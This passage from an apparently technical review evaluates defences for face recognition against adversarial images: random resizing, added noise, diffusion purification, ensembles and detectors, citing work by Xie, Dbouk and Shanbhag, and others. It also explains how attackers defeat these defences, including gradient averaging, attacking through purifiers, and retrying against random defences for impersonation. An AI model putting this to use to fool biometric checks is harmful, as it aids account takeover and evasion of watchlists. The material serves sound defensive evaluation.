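A filter that always does the same thing is easy to include in an attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, therefore proposed changing every image in an unpredictable way. Their image classifiers take pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The system picks a whole number $r$ from 299 to 330, resizes the picture to $r$ by $r$ pixels, and places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels. It then runs the unmodified network on the result. A picture of side $r$ fits into the frame in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

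$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

This should work because an iterative attack fits its perturbation to an exact arrangement of pixels. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and padding shifts them all, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the features it was meant to trigger. Even a tiny change can be enough. When Xie and colleagues enlarged images from 330 to 331 pixels, the Inception-v3 network correctly classified 97.8% of the Carlini–Wagner images, almost all of which had fooled it before.

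That result arises partly because the attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images lie just past the decision boundary and almost any disturbance can push them back. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, found that converting pixel values to whole numbers was enough to stop about 38% of one set of adversarial images from working. An attacker can avoid this by going further past the boundary. The much cruder FGSM attack, with a change of 10 levels, reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 52.4% despite random resizing, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

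Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Inception-v3 kept 96.9% accuracy when the Carlini–Wagner attacker was unaware of the defence, and 97.4% when the attacker fitted the perturbation to one fixed pattern of resizing and padding. Accuracy fell to 62.9% when the attacker fitted it to 21 patterns at once.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used gradient averaging to reduce this defence's accuracy to 0%. Its designers had considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible, but gradient averaging needs only a few random patterns at each step, however many exist.

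The defence lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the four networks that Xie and colleagues tested. Those figures slightly overstate the loss, because the test used only pictures that every network had already classified correctly, so random resizing could introduce mistakes but not correct any.

Random resizing also did well in a 2017 contest between defences. An adversarially trained network came second of 107 entries with random resizing, averaged over 30 patterns per picture, and 56th without it. However, the organisers ran every entry on the same attacked pictures, so no attack was tailored to this defence.

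### How these defences performed on a face network

Yang and colleagues included JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and random resizing with padding in the RobFR benchmark, but they do not say which face network they added these defences to. It was probably Softmax-IR, because its results are the closest to those for bit-depth reduction, the weakest of the three. The table gives the median change an attack needed, in levels, and includes the PGD-trained network for comparison.

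| Defence | Clean accuracy on LFW | $\ell_2$ dodging, BIM | $\ell_2$ dodging, Carlini–Wagner | $\ell_2$ impersonation, Carlini–Wagner | $\ell_\infty$ dodging, BIM | $\ell_\infty$ impersonation, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Softmax-IR) | 99.6% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 2.23 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
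| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 2.05 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 2.37 | 2.06 | 2.14 | 10.34 | 10.23 |

JPEG compression hinders BIM, the weaker attack, but does not move adversarial images further from the originals. With compression, BIM needs an $\ell_2$ change of 1.36 levels instead of 0.84. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which ran for 100 steps instead of BIM's 20, needs only 0.75, slightly less than with no defence.

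The $\ell_\infty$ figure of 2.77 is probably too high for the same reason, but no Carlini–Wagner result exists to check it because that attack is poorly suited to the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A variant of BIM with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, needed a change of only 2.58, even though it needs a larger change than plain BIM on all 15 undefended networks. This suggests that the individual gradients through JPEG compression were probably unreliable.

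Bit-depth reduction had no effect on the Carlini–Wagner dodging attack. Under BIM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it raised the change needed for dodging to 2.00 but lowered the change needed for impersonation from 1.41 to 1.12. Rounding may be enlarging small changes, but this is only a suggestion because the underlying network is uncertain.

Random resizing looks far better. It raised the Carlini–Wagner figure for dodging from 0.78 to 1.86, nearly as high as PGD training did. It added only about 12 mistakes on LFW's 6,000 pairs, compared with about 500 for PGD training. PGD training is much stronger against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but random resizing still increased the change needed for a successful attack by a factor of 2.7.

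This would be a good trade-off if it held against an attacker who knows the defence, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether their attacks averaged gradients over the random choices. If they did not, a proper white-box attack would lower the figure of 1.86. The fall could be large, because averaging removed all the apparent robustness in the precedent from image classifiers. There is weak evidence that averaging was missing from the results for the momentum version of BIM, which blends gradients from successive steps and so could make up for the lack of averaging. It again needed a smaller $\ell_\infty$ change than plain BIM (4.25 instead of 4.56), but it needed a larger $\ell_2$ change.

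Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If RobFR's binary search counts one lucky random pattern as a success, it records a change that works only occasionally, and a reliable attack would need a larger one. A sound test would average gradients during the attack and then check each finished image against many new patterns.

### Added noise

The simplest random defence adds an independent random number to every pixel value, in the hope that the noise will mask the perturbation. A rough calculation shows why this is harder than it sounds.

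Suppose the noise on each value is evenly spread between −25.5 and 25.5 levels, a tenth of the full range each way. Its standard deviation is 14.7 levels, about nine times the 1.66 levels that BIM needed to dodge Softmax-IR. But the attacker chooses the direction of every change so that all the effects add up, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. If a network responds linearly and is equally sensitive to all $n = 37{,}632$ values, the typical effect of the noise relative to that of the perturbation is

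$$\frac{14.7\,\sqrt{n}}{1.66\,n} = \frac{14.7}{1.66 \times 194} \approx 0.046.$$

The noise would therefore shift the distance between embeddings by only about 5% as much as the attacker has. About half the time, that is enough to undo a perturbation that lies exactly on the boundary. But an attacker who increases the perturbation by a tenth, to about 1.8 levels, would succeed on nearly every draw of the noise.

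Real networks do not respond linearly to so much noise, and the measured benefit is larger. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested noise of this size on image classifiers, both alone and followed by a filter. The table shows some of their ImageNet results for attackers who knew the network but not the defence. Accuracy under attack is averaged over nine attacks, with 100 adversarial pictures for each.

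| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| Four-bit colour | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| Noise, then four-bit colour | 67.9% | 61.0% |
| Median smoothing | 68.1% | 65.4% |
| Noise, then median smoothing | 66.5% | 57.0% |
| Noise alone | 67.8% | 64.0% |

Noise alone did as well as noise followed by four-bit colour, so the colour filter added nothing. Median smoothing alone did as well as either, and adding noise to it made both figures worse. The clean accuracies of the noisy versions come from only 200 pictures, so differences of two or three points between them may be chance. But losing five points or more would be far too much for a face recognition system, which normally has an error rate well under 1%.

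Sharad and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of three randomised defences. The first averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops of a picture. The second, region-based classification, takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies, though the team tested it with only one. The third, their own design, adds noise and then reduces the bit depth. The attacker tried to make the network assign 100 ImageNet pictures to randomly chosen classes, using gradient averaging, gradient substitution or both, depending on the defence.

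The attacks defeated all three defences but took longer. Without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to raise the average predicted probability of the attacker's chosen class to 0.8. Against noise followed by bit-depth reduction, it needed about 45 steps to reach 0.6, and about 140 when the noise was twice as large. Without randomness, a perturbation with a normalised $\ell_2$ size below 0.02 was enough for a confident wrong answer, but the attack needed more than 0.025 against the smaller noise and more than 0.035 against the larger.

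Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection where the attacker has little time or must keep the change very small. Attackers on face recognition systems rarely have either limit. They can do all the computing before contacting the system, and a perturbation of one or two levels would still be invisible if it grew by three quarters.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines noise with a much more powerful cleaning step. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones by removing a little noise at a time. The system first mixes the submitted image with random noise. With $x$ for the clean image, $\eta$ for the attacker's perturbation, $\varepsilon$ for the noise and $a$ for a number between 0 and 1, Dai and colleagues describe this step as

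$$z = \sqrt{a}\,(x+\eta) + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise from $z$ in many small steps, and the face network receives the result. The perturbation should disappear along with the noise, because the model was trained on ordinary photographs and restores what they usually contain.

The choice of $a$ involves a compromise. If $a = 0.9$ and pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels, while a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6. More noise would hide the perturbation better, but it would also hide more of the face. The model replaces the hidden parts with plausible detail, which may not match the real person's features. This matters less for an object classifier, since a lorry with slightly different details is still a lorry. With too little noise, part of the perturbation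 survives in the cleaned image. Dai and colleagues describe the right amount as difficult to find.

Shapira and colleagues tested DiffPure on face networks in a grey-box setting, alongside JPEG compression, blurring, random noise and three other filters. The attacker edited faces with either BoundStyle or DiffPrivate, computing the edits against the undefended network. For the ResNet network, these were the largest changes in the share of same-person pairs matched, compared with no defence:

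| Defence | Against DiffPrivate | Against BoundStyle |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple filter | +31.5 points | +6.0 points |
| DiffPure | +36.6 points | −6.0 points |
| StyleAT (adversarial training on edited faces) | +50.9 points | +33.3 points |

Cleaning affects the two attacks differently because their perturbations differ in scale. It can remove the faint pixel patterns on which DiffPrivate partly relies. BoundStyle concentrates more than 90% of its change in coarse patterns, such as the shading of a cheek or the outline of a nose, which cleaning must preserve to keep the face intact. DiffPure made BoundStyle more effective, probably because it left the edits in place and redrew some of the remaining detail that identified the person.

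An attacker who knows about DiffPure can include it in the attack. A crude way is to ignore purification when computing gradients, but computing the gradient through every denoising step is more accurate. Doing this directly requires storing the intermediate results of all the steps at once, which may not fit in a graphics card's memory. The attacker can instead store only the partly cleaned images and recompute the other results a few steps at a time while working backwards. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists such segment-by-segment computation through purifiers among the established methods of attacking image classifiers.

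Purification makes the attack much slower. Suppose it takes 100 denoising steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 5 seconds per image. Recomputing the steps and working backwards through them might take another 15 seconds, so each gradient takes 20 seconds. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step needs 2,000 gradients, which take about 11 hours on one graphics card, compared with a fraction of a second for an undefended network. The random draws can run in parallel, so 20 rented cards would finish in little over half an hour, which is a modest obstacle for someone trying to get into a bank account.

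Shapira and colleagues did not test DiffPure or the filters against an attacker who knew about the defence, so the gains in the table are upper limits on the gains against a white-box attacker. With StyleAT, which they did test this way, the RepVGG network matched 88.9% of LFW pairs under the strongest DiffPrivate attack when the attacker was unaware of the defence, but only 50.0% when the attacker computed the edits against the defended network.

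### Repeated attempts

Against a random defence, an adversarial image that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt will succeed at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 0.2, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$ for five attempts and 0.91 for eleven. Choosing a network at random creates the same problem as resizing the image at random.

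The system can reduce this risk by making several random versions of each image and taking a majority vote. If an image fools each version with probability $p = 0.2$, it fools the majority of five versions 5.8% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 26% of the time. But voting helps the attacker once $p$ exceeds 0.5. At $p = 0.6$, the image fools the majority 68% of the time. White-box attackers can run a copy of the whole defended system on their own computer, measure $p$ over thousands of random draws, and keep improving the image until it nearly always works.

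Randomness helps more against someone dodging a watchlist camera than against an impersonator who can keep trying. The dodger may appear in many video frames, and one match is enough to raise an alarm. If a worn pattern hides them in 80% of frames and the random choices are independent, it hides them in ten frames in a row only 11% of the time. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the frames are similar and a pattern that works in one is more likely to work in the next.

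### Delay and genuine users near the threshold

A single filter or random resize adds almost no delay, and Xie and colleagues report nearly no increase in running time. The delay grows when the system averages over many versions of an image. On a processor that runs the face network 100 times a second, averaging over 30 versions takes 0.3 seconds, which a user at a border gate would barely notice. Region-based classification, which uses 10,000 copies, would take 100 seconds. A graphics card can process many versions together, but a phone can process far fewer at once.

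Diffusion purification is the slowest of these defences, and Dai and colleagues consider it impractical for real-time use. They report that their purifier, which reduces fine detail and then restores it with a diffusion model, is on average 44 times faster than existing diffusion-based defences. That would cut the 5 seconds in the example above to about 0.1 seconds. But any speed-up also lets an attacker compute gradients through the purifier faster.

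Random defences also affect honest users, which overall clean accuracy can hide. Suppose a system uses the public ArcFace network's cosine threshold of 0.284, and random resizing shifts each cosine score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. A user whose photographs normally score 0.65 will never notice. A user who normally scores 0.30 because of an old or badly lit enrolment photograph will be rejected on 21% of attempts, though trying again under the same conditions will usually work. A stranger who normally scores 0.27 against the template should always be rejected, but now gets in on 24% of attempts and has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

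Averaging the cosine over 30 random versions would reduce the standard deviation to under 0.004 and nearly eliminate both problems, but it would also remove most of the unpredictability meant to hinder the attacker. Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for random resizing, at the threshold that maximises it, so the effect on users near a stricter threshold has yet to be measured. An operator can measure this by running each genuine and impostor pair many times through the complete system, with the cleaning step switched on, and counting how often the decision changes. The operator must also set the match threshold on cleaned images, because any filter that alters embeddings shifts the false match rate.

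## Are several models harder to fool than one?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several face networks. An ordinary ensemble adds little protection against a white-box attacker, who has the weights of all the networks. Researchers reported larger gains for special ensembles, but most of those gains shrank or disappeared under better attacks. An ensemble can help against an attacker who has the weights of only one network, because an image that fools that network may not fool the others.

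### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose a system has $M$ networks. Network $k$ computes the similarity $s_k(x') = f_k(x')\cdot f_k(x^r)$ between the submitted image and the reference photograph and has its own match threshold $\tau_k$.

The system can average the networks' similarities and accept when the mean exceeds a threshold. The attacker then runs PGD on the mean, adding the networks' gradients at each step. Joining the $M$ embeddings end to end and dividing by $\sqrt{M}$ gives a vector of length one, and the cosine between two such vectors equals the mean of the networks' cosines. The ensemble is therefore a wider network, and it is harder to attack than a single network only if its similarity responds less to pixel changes.

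The system can also require every network to report a match. An impersonator must then fool all of them at once, for example by minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\max\big(\tau_k - s_k(x'),\,0\big),$$

which reaches zero only when every similarity is at or above its threshold. A dodger needs to fool only one network and can choose the weakest. If $m_k$ is the minimum perturbation for network $k$ alone, the ensemble's minimum perturbations satisfy

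$$m^{\text{imp}} \ge \max_k m_k^{\text{imp}}, \qquad m^{\text{dodge}} = \min_k m_k^{\text{dodge}}.$$

In RobFR, the median change BIM needs for dodging is 1.17 levels on FaceNet, 1.53 on ArcFace and 1.59 on ResNet50. For impersonation, the medians are 1.31, 1.20 and 1.05 respectively. For pairs with these values, the agreement rule raises the change needed for impersonation to at least 1.31 levels but leaves dodging at 1.17. The rule suits a payment check, where impostors are the main worry. On a watchlist, it would help the people the operator is looking for to avoid a match. The operator might instead accept a match from any one network, which makes dodging harder but false alarms more common.

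Requiring all the networks to agree also rejects more genuine users. If each of three networks rejects 1% of them, the system rejects between 1% and 3%, depending on how often the networks reject the same people. An operator who lowers the thresholds to compensate loses some of the protection, because the impersonator then needs a lower similarity score from each network.

The third design picks one network at random for each query, with probability $\alpha_k$ for network $k$. The impersonator maximises the chance of acceptance,

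$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\alpha_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[s_k(x') > \tau_k\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if network $k$ accepts and 0 otherwise. An image that fools only the weakest of three equally likely networks gets through on a third of attempts, and at least once in five attempts 87% of the time. Randomising the image gives thousands of possible patterns, but here there are only three possibilities, so the attacker can check an image against all of them.

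### Why one image fools several networks

How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its networks respond to the same pixel changes. Suppose the networks respond linearly, their gradients all have the same length, and the cosine between any two gradients is $\rho$. Averaging the similarities then multiplies the $\ell_2$ change an attacker needs by

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}.$$

The same factor applies to impersonation under the agreement rule if the attacker starts equally far from every threshold. Three networks with unrelated gradients ($\rho = 0$) would multiply the change the attacker needs by 1.73, but at $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is only 1.22. Roughly the same holds for $\ell_\infty$ changes. It would take about 38 networks with unrelated gradients to match the factor of 6.2 that PGD training achieved against dodging in RobFR.

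*Multi-attacks* (2023) gives some evidence that averaging several models helps. The experiment used ten small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and searched for a single perturbation that would get many pictures classified as chosen classes at once. The more classifiers were averaged, the fewer pictures one perturbation could work on. Attacking many pictures at once is harder than attacking one, so the result does not show how much averaging protects a single picture.

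Face networks tend to have related gradients because they learn the same task from similar photographs. Yang and colleagues tested this by computing attacks on each of RobFR's 15 undefended networks, with 100 steps and a budget of 8 levels, and trying the images on the other 14. Attacks transferred well between networks of the same architecture family, and also transferred between networks trained with the margin losses AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace. Lightweight networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool with images made for other networks, possibly because many of them build on the same basic component, the residual unit. Attacks computed on FaceNet, which has a different architecture and uses the triplet loss, transferred worst.

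The linear estimate explains why attacks transfer so often with a budget of 8 levels. A perturbation computed on one network changes another network's similarity by about $\rho$ times as much as it changes the first's. If 1.5 levels fool the first network and $\rho$ is 0.2, about 7.5 levels should fool the second, which is within the budget.

Attackers can also make their images transfer better between models. Yang and colleagues found that face networks rely on different parts of the same face, so a perturbation may depend too much on the regions one network uses. At each step, their attack covers four small squares at new random positions around facial landmarks, which forces the perturbation to use the rest of the face as well. It transferred better than FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) raised transfer further,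 partly by varying the parameters of the network used to compute the attack.

Yang and colleagues suggest varying the models' architectures and losses to limit how well attacks transfer between them, as a defence against attackers who lack some of the weights. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, apply the same idea by giving each device one of several networks at random. They train the networks together, with a penalty whenever an attack on one also harms another. On CIFAR-10, with sets of three to eight classifiers, attacks transferred much less than with an earlier diversity method, and clean accuracy did not fall.

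A phone maker with eight such networks could ensure that a model extracted from one phone matched only one in eight of the others. But anyone who has a network's weights can still fool it easily. An attacker could buy more phones until they had most of the versions, or extract the model from the phone they wanted to unlock.

### Training networks to differ

Training networks separately does not make their weaknesses different, so several groups have added a term to the training loss that rewards diversity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promotion (ADP), which leaves each classifier's confidence in the right answer alone and makes the classifiers disagree about the wrong ones. Let $G$ be the average of the classifiers' predicted probabilities, and let each column of the matrix $V$ hold one classifier's probabilities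 for the wrong classes, scaled to length one. ADP subtracts

$$\alpha\,H(G) + \beta\,\log\det\big(V^{\top}V\big)$$

from the training loss, where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The determinant is zero when two columns coincide and largest when all are at right angles. An attack that pushes one classifier towards a particular wrong class should then push the others towards different ones.

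Three related methods act more directly on how the networks respond to pixel changes. GAL reduces the cosine between the networks' gradients, the $\rho$ in the formula above. DVERGE trains each network to rely on different fragile features from the others; these features are the faint patterns that attacks exploit. TRS combines dissimilar gradients with smoothness, because low transfer of attacks between networks provably requires both. Without smoothness, gradients that differ at the original photograph may line up after a small change to the pixels.

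In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including ADP. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, list GAL as broken too. They also warn that dissimilar gradients, which both GAL and TRS encourage, can make a standard attack on a random ensemble fail even though adversarial images exist.

Other kinds of ensemble have done little better. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles whose networks each see a differently transformed image were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) concludes that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to such attacks. Its authors got better results by giving each class a code and having different networks predict different parts of it, and adding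 adversarial training improved the results further. This method would need changes to work in an open-set face system, which has no fixed list of classes.

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* reports that an additional training step improved four existing ensemble defences under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But according to *CARE* (2024), a review of ensembles in security applications, it is still unclear whether ensembles increase robustness at all.

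### Diversity among face networks

ADP works on class probabilities, which a deployed face network does not produce. *Improving Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition Systems* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2020) tests whether ADP still helps when the system compares embeddings. The researchers trained three small MobileFaceNet networks on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people and averaged their embeddings. The attacker had all the weights and tried to impersonate a randomly chosen person in 500 pairs from another collection. The researchers measured the $\ell_2$ size of the change each successful attack needed.

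Three ordinary networks together were about as easy to fool as one. If their gradients had been unrelated, the change needed to fool them would have been 1.73 times as large by the linear estimate, so the gradients were probably closely aligned. This is what we would expect from RobFR's transfer results for networks with the same architecture, loss and training data. Adding ADP brought no clear improvement.

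Amada and colleagues then rewarded diversity among the embeddings, but this also failed. They trace the failure to the class vectors, one per person in the training data, which each network learns separately. Rotating all of a network's embeddings and class vectors together does not change its decisions. Two networks' embeddings of the same face can therefore point in very different directions, while an attack still moves each embedding towards that network's vector for the same wrong person.

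The researchers make all three networks share one set of class vectors. This gives the networks a common frame of reference, so the diversity term can make them respond differently to the same pixel change. The attacker then has to find one perturbation that moves all three embeddings towards the same person despite these differences. Sharing the vectors made the ensemble harder to fool, and adding the diversity term made it harder still. The researchers present these gains as curves and do not give an overall factor.

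Clean accuracy did not fall, as the table shows. CFP-FP compares frontal photographs with profiles, and AgeDB-30 compares photographs taken many years apart. The adversarially trained network comes from a comparison that the group added in *Adversarial Robustness for Face Recognition* (2021).

| System | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 99.30% | 89.60% | 94.22% |
| Three networks, ordinary training | 99.12% | 89.71% | 94.15% |
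| Three networks, ADP | 98.90% | 86.20% | 90.52% |
| Three networks, shared class vectors | 99.26% | 90.94% | 94.93% |
| Three networks, shared vectors and diverse embeddings | 99.40% | 89.97% | 95.15% |
| One network, adversarial training | 99.21% | 90.80% | 94.38% |

ADP lost 3.7 points on AgeDB-30, although the 2021 presentation describes it as losing no accuracy. Fooling the full method took larger perturbations than fooling the adversarially trained network, though Amada and colleagues concede that their evaluation was less varied than others. The adversarially trained network lost only 0.1 points on LFW, compared with more than 8 for RobFR's PGD-trained network, so it had probably learned to resist much smaller perturbations and was easier to outperform.

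The tests covered only impersonation, at a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error. The defence's designers ran the attacks themselves, and ADP and other ensembles also looked robust until other researchers attacked them. The method is promising because it reduces accuracy so little, but it needs an independent evaluation that includes dodging.

### Random ensembles and the ARC attack

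Picking a network at random initially seemed much better than using a single one. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues introduced boosted adversarial training, which takes an ordinary adversarially trained classifier and trains a second one on images that fool the first. The system picks one of the two at random for each query. With ResNet-20, a small network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.7% to 61.1% at an attack budget of 8/255.

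Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this gain came from a flaw in the test. The usual attack on a randomised defence raises the average loss over all the defence's random choices. With only two networks, this average can be computed exactly, so the attack looked thorough.

A simple example with two classifiers shows what goes wrong. Suppose each is right as long as its score is positive, and both scores start at 1. Moving a distance $u$ in one direction lowers the first score to $1-u$. Moving a distance $v$ at right angles to it lowers the second to $1-v$. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.2, so

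$$\sqrt{u^2+v^2} \le 1.2.$$

Using the whole budget on $u$ lowers the first score to −0.2, which fools the first classifier, and so the system, half the time. But the attack on the average loss treats both classifiers alike and ends at $u = v = 0.85$. Both scores are still 0.15, so the image fools neither classifier. The tester records perfect robustness even though an adversarial image exists.

The point where both scores are 0.15 has the highest average loss, so a more thorough search would still favour it. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the standard attack ten random restarts and kept the result with the highest loss, measured robust accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%. If the two classifiers' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel completely, and an attack that starts midway between the classifiers never moves.

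Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), deals with the networks one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each, it estimates the nearest decision boundary from the gradient and adds enough of a change in that direction to cross it, if the boundary is within reach. It keeps the change only if the system's average accuracy does not rise, and then repeats the whole process from the new image. For linear classifiers with two classes, they proved that ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists and every classifier was right to begin with. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the attack worked much better on them too:

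| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, standard attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every random pair was less robust than its first network alone. The same happened on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. One network had a robust accuracy of 24.3%. The pair appeared to reach 35.9%, but under the ARC attack it reached only 19.5%. Picking the first network about 90% of the time had seemed to work best, but under ARC it was best to use only the first network.

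Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a random ensemble from three DVERGE classifiers. Each was about 87% accurate on images made to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images made to fool itself. The standard attack left the ensemble with 43.4% accuracy, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, while ARC left it with 14.9%. For the three classifiers' average accuracy to be that low, all three must have been wrong on the same image in at least 55% of cases. One image could therefore fool all three despite the low transfer between them, because an attacker with all the weights can search for such an image directly. DVERGE was not designed for random selection, so this result does not measure how robust its networks are when their outputs are averaged.

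Testers can make the same mistake with a face recognition system that chooses among networks at random. If they attack only the average distance between embeddings, every similarity score may come close to its threshold without crossing it, so no network is fooled. A sound test would also attack each network in turn and count how many networks each resulting image fools.

### The re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

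A newer defence gets some of the variety of an ensemble from a single network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) stack several noisy copies of a picture, at different resolutions, into one input. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions to limit the influence of any one layer. CrossMax shifts the scores so that each layer's top class scores zero, then shifts them again so that each class's highest score across the layers is zero. It then uses the third-highest score for each class. The defence needs only one pass through the network and no adversarial training.

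Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that both the randomness and CrossMax masked the gradients. They trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it at a budget of 8/255, adding one improvement at a time. Its robust accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
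| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from only 100 test pictures, but the fall is far too large to be chance. None of the improvements was new. The team also tested the original attack on a modified classifier for which an adversarial image always existed nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so running this test before publication would have revealed the problem.

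The first version of the re-evaluation applied several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's change from the previous result instead of the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total change could reach 160/255, twenty times the stated limit, and argued that the defence keeps some robustness when the limit is enforced. Zhang and colleagues corrected the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking the size of the changes with a separate program. The defence does keep some robustness, but much less than adversarial training provides.

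### Delay, memory and stored templates

Averaging the networks' outputs or requiring them to agree means running every network for every query. On a processor that runs one network 100 times a second, three networks take 30 milliseconds instead of 10, which few users would notice. Random selection runs only one network per query, so it adds no delay. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider this its main attraction.

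All three designs must keep every network in memory, or at least in storage. At four bytes per parameter, each of RobFR's IResNet50 networks takes about 174 megabytes, so three need about 520. A server can easily hold that much, but it is a lot for a phone app. Three copies of RobFR's smallest network would need only about 14 megabytes, but lightweight networks are easier to attack, so one larger network may be a better use of the space.

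The system must also store a template from each network for every enrolled person, because embeddings from separately trained networks are not comparable. Random selection needs all these templates too, since any network may be picked for the next query. A template of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so a gallery of a million people grows from 2 gigabytes to 6 with three networks. Amada and colleagues' design avoids the extra storage by averaging the three embeddings into one template.

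Replacing a network is more troublesome than storing extra templates. The operator must compute new templates from the enrolment photographs, and if it deleted the photographs to protect privacy, everyone has to enrol again. With three separately trained networks, replacements can be three times as frequent. The attacker also needs more computation, but 20 passes through each of three networks instead of one still take only a fraction of a second on a graphics card.

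## Can a detector catch adversarial faces?

A detector looks for signs that somebody may have altered an image, such as disagreement between several networks about a face, and leaves the recognition network unchanged. If it finds such signs, the system can reject the image, ask for another or try to clean it. The best detectors catch nearly all attacks that are not designed to evade them, but an attacker who also has the detector's weights can usually evade it by changing the image somewhat more.

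A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of untouched images it flags. Most detectors score each image and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold increases both rates. As with true and false match rates, neither rate is very informative without the other.

### What a detector measures

The simplest detectors use only the pixels. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers. Most describe the strength and direction of edges, and nine describe how the image divides between coarse and fine detail. A small classifier predicts from these numbers whether the image is adversarial. This can work because many attacks add fine detail that ordinary photographs lack.

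Other detectors use the recognition network's internal features. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) measure how far an image's features lie from the typical features of 500 known people after each of the 16 blocks of layers in a face network. This gives 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances. An attacked photograph starts as a picture of one person, but its features end up near somebody else's, so the distances may change from block to block in an unusual way. The researchers train a second, much smaller network to recognise such patterns.

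A detector can also filter the image and measure how far the embedding moves. With $g$ for the filter, the score is

$$r(x) = 1 - f(x)\cdot f(g(x)).$$

Mild blurring should barely move the embedding of an untouched photograph, but it may undo a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. The difference can be small. In the worked example with the public ArcFace network, dodging moved the embedding by 24°. Even if blurring undid this completely, the score would be only 0.09, and blurring a poor-quality photograph might move its embedding just as far.

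The last approach measures disagreement, either between separate networks or between random versions of one network. To make random versions, the system switches off a different random selection of the network's internal units on each run, a technique called dropout. If $f_1, \dots, f_L$ are the versions and their embeddings have length one, the spread is

$$U(x) = 1 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} f_j(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

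It is zero when every version gives the same embedding and grows as they diverge.

### FaceGuard

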